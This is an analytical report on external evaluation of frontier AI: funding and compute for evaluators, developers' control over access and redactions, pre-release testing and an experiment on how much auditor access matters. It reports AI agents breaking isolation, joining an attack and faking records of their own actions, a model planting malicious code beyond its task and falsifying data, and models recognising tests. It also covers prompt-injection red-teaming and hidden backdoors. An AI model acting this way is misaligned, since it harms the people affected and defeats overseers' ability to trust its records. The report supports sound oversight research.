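About $46 million of this, or 80%, is cloud computing or credits from NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and OpenMined. The companies presumably valued their own gifts, so the list-price problem with METR's tokens applies here too.

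Companies' share of NAIRR as a whole is harder to work out, because the list doesn't include a dollar value for the government's supercomputers. A rough estimate is possible from the number of chips. The public systems that Dahan and colleagues list include 1,360 of NVIDIA's H100 and related Grace Hopper processors, which could supply about 11.9 million GPU-hours a year. Voltage Park, a cloud company, has given one million H100-hours. NAIRR shares the public machines with other research. If its projects got all of the machines' time, Voltage Park's gift would equal about one month of their public supply, and if they got a tenth, it would equal about ten months. Companies' share of the GPU time could therefore be small or close to half.

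Voltage Park's gift of GPUs creates little conflict of interest for evaluators, because the company has no frontier model for academics to criticise. The conflict is greater with closed models, because access to them under the pilot depends on what companies give. The federal agencies on NSF's list contribute computers, data, software and expertise, but no tokens.

The companies can also limit what researchers do with the resources they contribute. OpenAI set aside up to $1 million of its pledge for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society, which is the most useful contribution on the list for evaluators. The full $1 million would cover about 62 projects at $16,000 each. Anthropic promised Claude access for ten researchers working on climate change, which is a reasonable contribution to climate science but doesn't help anyone who wants to test Claude's safeguards.

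Every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government computers can ask for their applications to be hidden from the other partners. This option isn't available to applicants who want OpenAI's tokens, so OpenAI may see a plan to test its model before the researcher has an account. Including suppliers is practical because they know what their systems can handle, and reviewers judge each proposal before the committee meets. But a public programme could easily keep developers out of decisions about research on their own models.

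Company support can also stop. Cloud services from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google were on pause in September 2025 and still were in January 2026, though this may only mean that projects had used up the original pledges.

NSF could avoid most of this by buying tokens itself. Replacing the $1 million that OpenAI pledged for safety and evaluation research would take about 3% of a $30 million annual budget. OpenAI would still sell the tokens and set the rules for using them, but it would no longer choose which subjects to support or help match the projects.

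### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain is spending more on GPUs. Its AI Research Resource gives researchers time on public supercomputers, including Dawn at Cambridge. Highways Magazine reported that the government plans to expand it twentyfold, using part of the £2 billion for AI in the 2025 spending review. Finishing the expansion within the four years that the money covers would require slightly more than doubling capacity every year.

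UKRI, the agency that funds most public research in Britain, expects to spend up to £250 million on cloud computing for the resource and £36 million on upgrading Dawn. The £250 million is slightly more than the £240 million the government originally gave AISI for four years. It is about 11 times the $30 million for NAIRR, although the NAIRR money was for one year and the British money will probably cover several.

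Evaluators have to share this computing with researchers of every kind, from drug discovery to environmental modelling. UKRI's announcement mentions no credits for closed models, so a British academic could use the expanded resource to run GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro but would need separate funding to test GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply credits to the government's AI Biosecurity Lab, and the government could ask for a much smaller allowance for academic evaluators. Buying the credits instead would leave evaluators less dependent on the companies.

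### What $16,000 buys

Suppose a researcher receives the $16,000 of tokens in the model request and wants to test GPT-6.2 Astra on long tasks, in which the model works as an agent and takes many steps without help. AISI's cyber range is a useful guide to the cost, at a median of $168 for a successful run:

$16,000 ÷ $168 ≈ 95 runs

That sounds like a lot, but a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a researcher needs many runs to estimate how often it succeeds. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is about

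1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of runs. If the model succeeds half the time, 95 runs on one task give a margin of 10 percentage points either way. Splitting the money between two models that cost the same leaves 47 runs each, and the margin on the difference between them grows to 20 points. A study of ten tasks, with ten runs of each of two models, would cost $33,600, more than twice the award.

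The cyber range is an expensive test, and the same budget would pay for more runs of shorter tasks. The public version of Astra might refuse to attack a network, so the calculation applies better to long tasks in harmless subjects, such as software engineering, than to hacking.

Open-weight models are cheaper to test. At the prices AISI used for a 100-million-token cyber test, $16,000 would pay for about 190 tests of Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, 350 of GLM-5.2 or 13,000 of DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for tokens from a commercial provider, so a researcher who only wants to put questions to an open model may not need public GPUs either. A few hundred dollars would pay for more than 100 of these tests on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

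The 50,000 GPU-hours in the other model request are more useful to a researcher who needs the weights. If a large open model occupies eight GPUs, the award keeps it running for 6,250 hours, or about 260 days. That would be enough time for about 400 consecutive agent runs of the same length as the median Astra run, or more if the software handled several at once. The researcher could also record the model's internal activity throughout, which ordinary API access would not allow.

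### Studies that public computing supports

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes several academic projects that study or test AI systems. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University uses DeltaAI, a public supercomputer, to let researchers explore the internal computations of large language models. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into hiding malicious code in normal-looking output. Cornell researchers trained and tested AI systems in KnotGym, a simulated environment for untying and tying knots. The systems did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex.

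These examples show that public GPUs help academics most in developing new methods for examining models, attacking models by retraining them, and building tests that other evaluators later run on closed models. Other researchers can check the results because they can get the same weights. NSF chose the examples to promote the programme, so they don't show what a typical project achieves.

Findings from open models apply to frontier models only with some delay and uncertainty. AISI found a gap of four to seven months in cyber abilities, so an academic who studies dangerous hacking skills in a leading open model may be seeing roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier. Findings about safeguards are harder to generalise because each developer builds its own, so a weakness in DeepSeek's model may not exist in Claude.

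Academics can't use GPUs or ordinary credits to get an unreleased model, the hidden reasoning of a closed one, or a version without safeguards. Even with access, they could wait up to three months for NAIRR's approval, which would make testing before release impractical. NAIRR also doesn't pay for human experts, so a study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work would need a separate grant for most of its cost.

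NAIRR requires projects to make their research products openly available. This suits most academic work but is awkward for a test whose questions have to stay secret. An evaluator building such a test would need NAIRR to accept publication of the method and results without the questions.

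## How dependence on access affects what evaluators report

Academics can study open-weight models on public computers, but anyone who wants to examine a developer's internal systems needs the developer's permission. That gives the developer influence over an evaluator even if it pays no fee. The developer chooses who gets access, helps set the questions and the time allowed, and may have a right to approve the report before publication or redact parts of it. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may also soften its findings without being asked. A contract can limit most of the developer's powers, but it can do little about an evaluator's worry that it won't be invited back.

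METR is the best organisation to study here because it describes its terms in more detail than most evaluators. It also takes no money from AI companies, so the pressures it describes come from access, free tokens and working relationships.

A developer's choice of evaluator is the hardest of these influences to assess. A company will naturally invite people it trusts with confidential information, and METR has a record of protecting it. But a company might also prefer an evaluator it expects to be lenient, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to the choice. Newcomers are at a disadvantage either way, since an organisation that has never worked inside a developer can't show that it handles confidential material well.

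### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report covering all four.

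The companies had no right to approve that public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR called this a "meaningful improvement" on earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. The improvement is substantial because a company that only receives notice can't bury a report by withholding approval, and has to persuade METR to change something.

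The terms also protected the companies by letting any of them leave the pilot silently before it approved the release of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. The right to leave gave each company leverage during the work, because METR wanted a report on the whole industry and would have lost part of it if a company left.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. It says the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, with no note in the text. So although the report states at the top that no other redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, the companies may still have redacted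 quite a lot.

METR acknowledged that its need for strong relationships with companies led it to offer the silent exit and to contest relatively few redactions. It also held back some unflattering claims, which it described as "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Most editors would cut such claims, so the omission matters only if METR would have kept equally weak praise, and METR doesn't address this.

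METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. The lack of comparisons was probably a greater loss to readers than the missing claims, because a regulator or a large customer would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring. But the four competitors might not have agreed to be ranked, so the alternative may have been no report.

METR still stands by its claims and conclusions. It says that the withheld claims were weak or marginal, that the unmarked redactions weren't important to its conclusions, and that no company could block the report. It also says that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments need clearer disclosure standards. The defence is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, and METR says its relationships affected some of its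 judgements.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had a narrower scope. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes it as the only external investigation of the incident and reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, worked on seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names the researchers as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

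METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms the number of researchers, days and questions, but it makes the time limit look less severe. OpenAI planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. After METR questioned how OpenAI had put together the data in its first private report, OpenAI invited the team back for two more days. METR then pointed out in a second private report that the set of transcripts was incomplete, and OpenAI arranged a third visit and supplied a fuller set. The investigators published on 26 August, four weeks after they first arrived.

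Even so, six days on site was very little time. The team had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. To read every transcript during the visits, each of the three would have had to read about 72 a day. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

Free tokens were essential to METR's work. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. At the rate used in TasteVal, three researchers working full time for the four weeks would have cost about $57,000, a seventh as much. The team also needed the unusually high rate limits OpenAI gave it to analyse so much material so quickly.

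The restrictions on scope probably affected the findings more than anything else in the agreement. METR could examine how the agents organised the attack, why they joined it and how they tampered with their own transcripts. It could not examine earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also set the range of dates the investigation covered. The report therefore provides useful evidence on what the agents did but little evidence on whether OpenAI's managers responded well. Readers can at least see this gap, because OpenAI agreed at the outset to let the investigators describe the general scope and terms.

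Readers can see many of the redactions. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures. These cuts make the report less vivid and a little harder to check, but readers can still follow the argument.

The effect of METR's concern for future investigations is harder to judge. The investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders to investigate after a serious incident. METR says this affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims on the questions in scope. An evaluator could feel this pressure even if it never wanted to work with OpenAI again, because it might worry about reducing other evaluators' access.

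METR faces this pressure largely because the investigation was voluntary. According to Goyal and colleagues, the break-in did not trigger California's reporting law, SB 53, which covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents". If the law had required OpenAI to admit investigators, METR would have had much less reason to worry about discouraging the next company.

The published findings were still embarrassing for OpenAI. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had faked some of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

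OpenAI published a separate report that drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators didn't see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their involvement isn't an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. One reason is that outsiders can then judge the evaluator as well as the developer, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report could interpret the incident about as well as the people who wrote it, although they did not publish their prompts or code.

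### METR's embedded team at Anthropic

The arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026 gives METR more access and more control. EconoTimes reports that METR's six staff can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information. But it decides whether a passage belongs in one of those categories, so they limit its redactions only to the extent that it interprets them narrowly.

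Anthropic justifies embedding evaluators by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can instead examine the material and share their evidence and conclusions. This is a sensible way to handle secrets, but the public gains much less if the evaluators can share only their conclusions.

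Access also achieves little if nobody acts on the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. The argument is good, but Apollo also had an interest in better terms, because it wrote this about six weeks before its own pilot with OpenAI.

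### The redacted report on Anthropic's research

The most serious dispute over redaction concerns a separate METR project, which began two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It received internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself.

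METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it has over the embedded team's reports. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had used this right, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

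METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The public evidence alone is compatible with a wide range of answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The low end of that range would hardly matter, but the high end would be alarming. METR settled on a figure near 2 partly because of evidence that outsiders can't see. The redactions didn't change its conclusion, but they removed much of the evidence a sceptic would need to check it.

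Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, made the same argument and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The safety argument is real, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Only someone who has read the missing passages can judge how much of the redaction each reason explains.

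METR has read the passages Anthropic redacted, and it repeated Anthropic's explanation for the redactions without endorsing it. It said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". But when METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it found the redactions justified on balance. A verdict like that from an evaluator that has seen the full text can help readers, and METR should give one whenever a company removes important evidence.

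### Parliament asks for the full text

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for either the unredacted report or an explanation of each redaction by 4 December, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic met the deadline but provided neither. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, gave one general explanation for all the redactions, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

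Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a second letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointing out that keeping the report unpublished doesn't require keeping it from a parliamentary committee. This request is harder to refuse, because competitors would learn nothing from a copy that stayed confidential. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, but it could let a few committee members read the report in a secure room.

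Another option would be to ask AISI to read the full report and tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. AISI already handles unreleased models and has the necessary expertise. But it also relies on Anthropic's cooperation for its own tests, so it would face some of the same pressure as METR.

### Terms that differ from one job to the next

METR's terms have not improved steadily. The table compares six pieces of its work from 2026.

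| Work | Date | Developer's power over the public text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | May | No approval of the report, but redaction of non-public information and a silent exit |
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | June | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it |
| Hugging Face investigation | August | Redaction of non-public information, except the general scope and terms |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | October | Veto over publication and redaction of any part |
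| Assessment of Anthropic's research | November | Redaction of non-public information, which METR could disclose |
| Embedded team at Anthropic | From October | No veto, but redaction within categories that Anthropic interprets |

A month after publishing a report that no company could block, METR agreed to make its test of GPT-5.6 Sol subject to the developer's approval. The October review was also subject to a veto, because METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. METR seems to negotiate each agreement separately, so good terms with one company don't guarantee the same terms for the next report.

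A developer may also choose not to redact anything. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic made no redactions, and that during Anthropic's review of their draft they made small changes to wording and method but changed none of their conclusions. But their own assessment was fairly light and based entirely on Anthropic's report, so the company had less to object to than in an 11-week study with internal data.

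### Criticism that got through

METR has also published disagreements with Anthropic while Anthropic held redaction rights. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement was over how Anthropic described its own speed-up. Its public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Outsiders could not have made this correction without the private figures, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

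An evaluator's criticism can also change the developer's document. METR (2026) published its original review of Anthropic's February risk report alongside an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers could see what METR thought before and after the exchange, which is much more useful than a statement that the company had commented on a draft.

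Developers evidently give access to some evaluators who won't praise them, but a developer can tolerate a critical conclusion while withholding the evidence for it. Anthropic did both on 5 November, when METR published its disagreement about the threshold and its heavily redacted assessment.

### Why nobody can measure how often evaluators soften findings

To calculate how often evaluators soften their findings, a researcher would need to know what they would have written without any pressure:

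share softened = critical findings dropped or weakened ÷ critical findings without pressure

Suppose, hypothetically, that one evaluator would report 10 serious problems and another 20 if they didn't depend on access, but each publishes only eight without softening them. The first has softened or dropped 20% of its findings and the second 60%, yet outsiders see eight serious problems from each.

Ranking evaluators by how often they admit to pressure would penalise those that are most open with their readers. METR admits that its relationships affected its work, while another evaluator might give way to pressure more often and never mention it.

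METR's experience also doesn't provide a reliable estimate for the whole field. Donors have committed tens of millions of dollars to METR, so it could survive a quarrel with a developer better than a small firm that depends on fees. That suggests other evaluators may soften their findings more. But METR's research depends heavily on private access, so an evaluator that tests only public models may feel less pressure.

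Earlier drafts would provide better evidence. METR wrote private reports for the four companies in its pilot and at least two for OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. An outside reader bound by confidentiality could compare them with the public versions, count the critical findings that were removed or softened, and check whether accuracy or secrecy justified each change. This would show the effect of companies' comments and redactions, but not what evaluators left out of their first drafts to avoid trouble.

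## Which models and risks get tested, and when compute can replace access

A developer that controls access can influence what evaluators write, and it decides whether they see a model before release. Evaluators also need money for staff and tokens, and their funders usually care about particular risks. Together, developers and funders largely determine which models and risks outsiders test.

### Who gets in before release

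OpenAI and Anthropic regularly let outsiders test new models before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists tests of hacking skills by CAISI, AISI and Irregular, and CAISI also tested the model on biology. According to Anthropic, METR tested whether Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists more testers, including four private red-teaming organisations that OpenAI doesn't name.

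The table covers seven releases from 2026.

| Model | Developer | Outside testers | Subjects | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | CAISI, AISI, Irregular | Biology, hacking | Before release |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | METR, AISI | Automated AI research (METR) | Before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, four others | Alignment, biology, hacking, safeguards | Before release (three days for Apollo) |
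| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | AISI | Hacking | Before release (four days) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | CAISI, AISI | General ability, hacking | After release |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | CAISI, AISI | General ability, hacking, safeguards | After release |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | CAISI, AISI | Hacking | After release |

Developers choose which testers to name, so the table may leave some out. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI have also given METR access to models. The three Chinese developers may give Chinese organisations access to models before release, but CAISI and AISI had to wait until the release.

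The delay matters more for these three models than it would for a closed one. If a late test finds a serious danger in a closed model, the developer can still restrict it, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Outsiders therefore have the most reason to test open-weight models early, yet they are testing them after the closed ones.

### Which risks attract testers

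Outside testing of GPT-6 Astra mostly covered weapons, hacking and misbehaviour by the model itself. SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology, and Irregular ran three suites of hacking challenges. Gray Swan checked whether malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file could hijack the model, and the four unnamed organisations tried to break its safeguards. AISI and Apollo looked for sabotage and deception. OpenAI reports only its own results on protections for teenagers, conversations about mental health, medical answers and factual errors.

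Funding explains much of this pattern. Governments pay for work on weapons and hacking because these threaten national security, and security firms can sell the same skills to other customers. There are few buyers for an independent test of how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager. Reuel and colleagues found that academics and other third parties evaluate many social effects after release. These evaluators usually lack the access that security testers get.

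Limited access is a more likely explanation for another gap. OpenAI ran five tests of whether Astra could speed up AI research, but the card describes no outside test of this risk. One of the five used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's internal experiments, and another used the company's own hardware. An outsider could build only less realistic substitutes. METR's work on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that a developer can choose to let others examine this risk.

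AISI's part of the Astra card shows what an outside tester can add. After several models had attacked real open-source projects, AISI built a simulation in which Astra had a difficult hacking task and what looked like accidental internet access. Astra took out-of-scope actions, such as planting malicious code, in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so the rate in real use could be lower. The finding is still awkward for OpenAI because the card presents Astra as better aligned than its predecessor.

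The government tests of Chinese models cover fewer risks. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and its joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 include no tests for deception or sabotage. That fits CAISI's focus on national security and on how far China is behind, but a donor could usefully pay somebody to study these risks in Chinese models.

### Three days with Astra

Apollo had three days to test Astra, and for two of them it had fast access to a version with a visible chain of thought. It found little misbehaviour. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra often recognised in its reasoning that it was being tested. At its highest effort setting, it did so in about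 half of the samples.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found no frontier company that had given outsiders more than the 20 business days of access in the EU's Code of Practice. The paper reports that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo's three days of access a year later suggest that little has changed.

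In a few days, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they rarely have time to design a new test, fix a bug in an old one or repeat a failed run. More money only partly makes up for the lack of time. An evaluator with generous rate limits can run many attempts at once, but GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardest cyber range took 42.6 hours. In three days, an evaluator could finish one run of that length but wouldn't have time to learn from the result and finish another.

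Longer tests also require more supervision from the developer's staff and may delay the release. The developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the version it releases isn't the one outsiders tested. Something similar happened with GPT-5.5's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that this version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. That may well be true, but the public had no independent confirmation of it.

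### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues list three things a developer can give evaluators: time, access to the model, and information about it, such as what its training data contained, how its safeguards work and what the developer's own tests found. They combine these into three access levels, which they believe match the standards of "appropriate" access in the Code of Practice.

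At the lowest level, AL1, evaluators can query the model, read its chain of thought, and switch off its safety filters. They also get a version that doesn't refuse requests and versions saved earlier in training. At AL2, they can also retrain the model on their own data and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. At AL3, they can also see and change the model's internal activity. AL1 and AL2 require at least 20 business days, and AL3 requires more.

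Apollo's work on Astra would not meet even AL1's time requirement. The four red-teaming organisations had access closer to AL2 in one respect, because OpenAI showed them which layer of its safeguards had blocked each attempt. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could clearly provide AL2 access today. As of January 2026, they had found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model at AL3.

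Deeper access can save time and tokens. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and picks the right one 70% of the time. An evaluator who can see the model's probability for each letter learns this from one query. An evaluator who sees only the answers would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points after 100 queries. The saving is much smaller for a hacking task that takes thousands of steps, because no single probability gives the chance of success.

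Other kinds of access have no good substitute. A backdoor may stay hidden until a user types a particular phrase, and outsiders who can only query the model would have to guess it. Charnock and colleagues argue that such flaws are very hard to find by querying, even for an evaluator with the full training data. A funder that pays for more queries to find them is probably wasting its money.

### Testing a model without permission

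A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer stop others from testing it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It didn't use Z.ai's API, so Z.ai couldn't see the questions, limit the speed or close CAISI's account.

CAISI first repeated two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then tested the model on hacking, software, science and mathematics. On two of the harder benchmarks, it gave the model up to 1 million "weighted tokens" for each task:

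weighted tokens = *O* + 0.23 × *U* + 0.02 × *T*

where *O* is the text the model writes, *U* is the new text it reads, and *T* is everything it reads, including repeats. The low weight on *T* matters because an agent rereads its earlier work at almost every step. One that wrote 400,000 tokens, read 1 million tokens of new text and reached 15 million in total reading would use 930,000 weighted tokens.

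GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused to develop an exploit in CAISI's ten agent tasks. CAISI's report covered hacking, agent security and safeguards, on which Z.ai had published no results of its own.

CAISI didn't publish what the test cost. If it had rented eight GPUs for three weeks at an assumed $3 an hour each, the bill would have been about $12,000. Two researchers working full time for the same period, at the rate used in TasteVal, would have cost about $29,000. CAISI used three types of GPU and may have needed many more than eight. Even when a model's weights are free, evaluators still have to pay for compute and staff.

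CAISI also needed American developers' help. To compare GLM-5.2 with the best closed models, it tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had some safeguards switched off and weren't available to ordinary customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic had refused, CAISI could still have tested the Chinese model but would have known less about how far behind it was.

CAISI had the weights but didn't use them to remove the model's trained refusals, as a determined attacker could. It acknowledges that its safeguard results therefore show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts. An evaluator with more staff could also have tested the model with its refusals removed, without needing anyone's permission.

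Kimi K3 was harder to test because Moonshot released it about a week and a half before it planned to publish the weights. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes explain that the way the model was hosted limited them to a few cyber tests. Their overall hacking score came from one 41-task benchmark, so its margin of error was wider than for other models. They published on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. Waiting would have allowed a fuller test, but an early warning was probably more useful.

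Independent testing can also correct a developer's choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, using a set of tests that included some DeepSeek couldn't have seen. Outsiders can't rerun CAISI's private tests, but CAISI committed to the whole set before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard against picking the tests that make DeepSeek look worst.

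### An experiment on what access is worth

An evaluator of a closed model may have money but no way to get deeper access. Goyal and colleagues, with a grant from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tried to measure how far other resources can make up for this. They built simulated auditors and varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and its "compute", by which they meant its size. Each auditor was a probe, a small neural network they trained to carry out the audit.

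They measured the quality of the audit at every combination:

quality = *P*(access, queries, probe size)

If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, access and queries can replace each other at that level of quality. If extra queries never improve the result, they cannot make up for missing access. The team made this comparison for three tasks.

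| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Estimating unfairness | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detecting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detecting lies | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The classifiers were tiny networks that took five numbers and gave a yes-or-no answer. The language models were versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

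In the fairness task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Seeing more of the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because an auditor can estimate the gap by collecting more of the model's answers. With simple counting, halving the error takes about four times as many queries.

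The manipulation task imitated a dishonest developer that receives one query but returns the model's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by the chance that they would find a random manipulated answer more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Auditors that saw only the final yes or no scored about 0.50, however many queries they made and however large the probe was. The raw number behind the answer added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05. (Hidden layers are the intermediate stages of a network's calculation.)

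Those gains brought the average to only about 0.69, so access was necessary but didn't make the typical auditor reliable. Once auditors could see inside the model, more queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely did.

### One layer of a language model

The lie detection experiment used transcripts in which a language model had to judge whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 transcripts.

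| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---:|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts therefore almost made up for the missing layer. This could be worth the money because short replies cost very little to generate, although someone has to establish which ones are lies. An auditor wanting a score of 0.98 would also need the layer.

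Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. When auditors saw only the text of the reply, they scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could fully replace access to the hidden layers. A rule that gave auditors the same access to every model could therefore give them more than they need for one model and too little for another.

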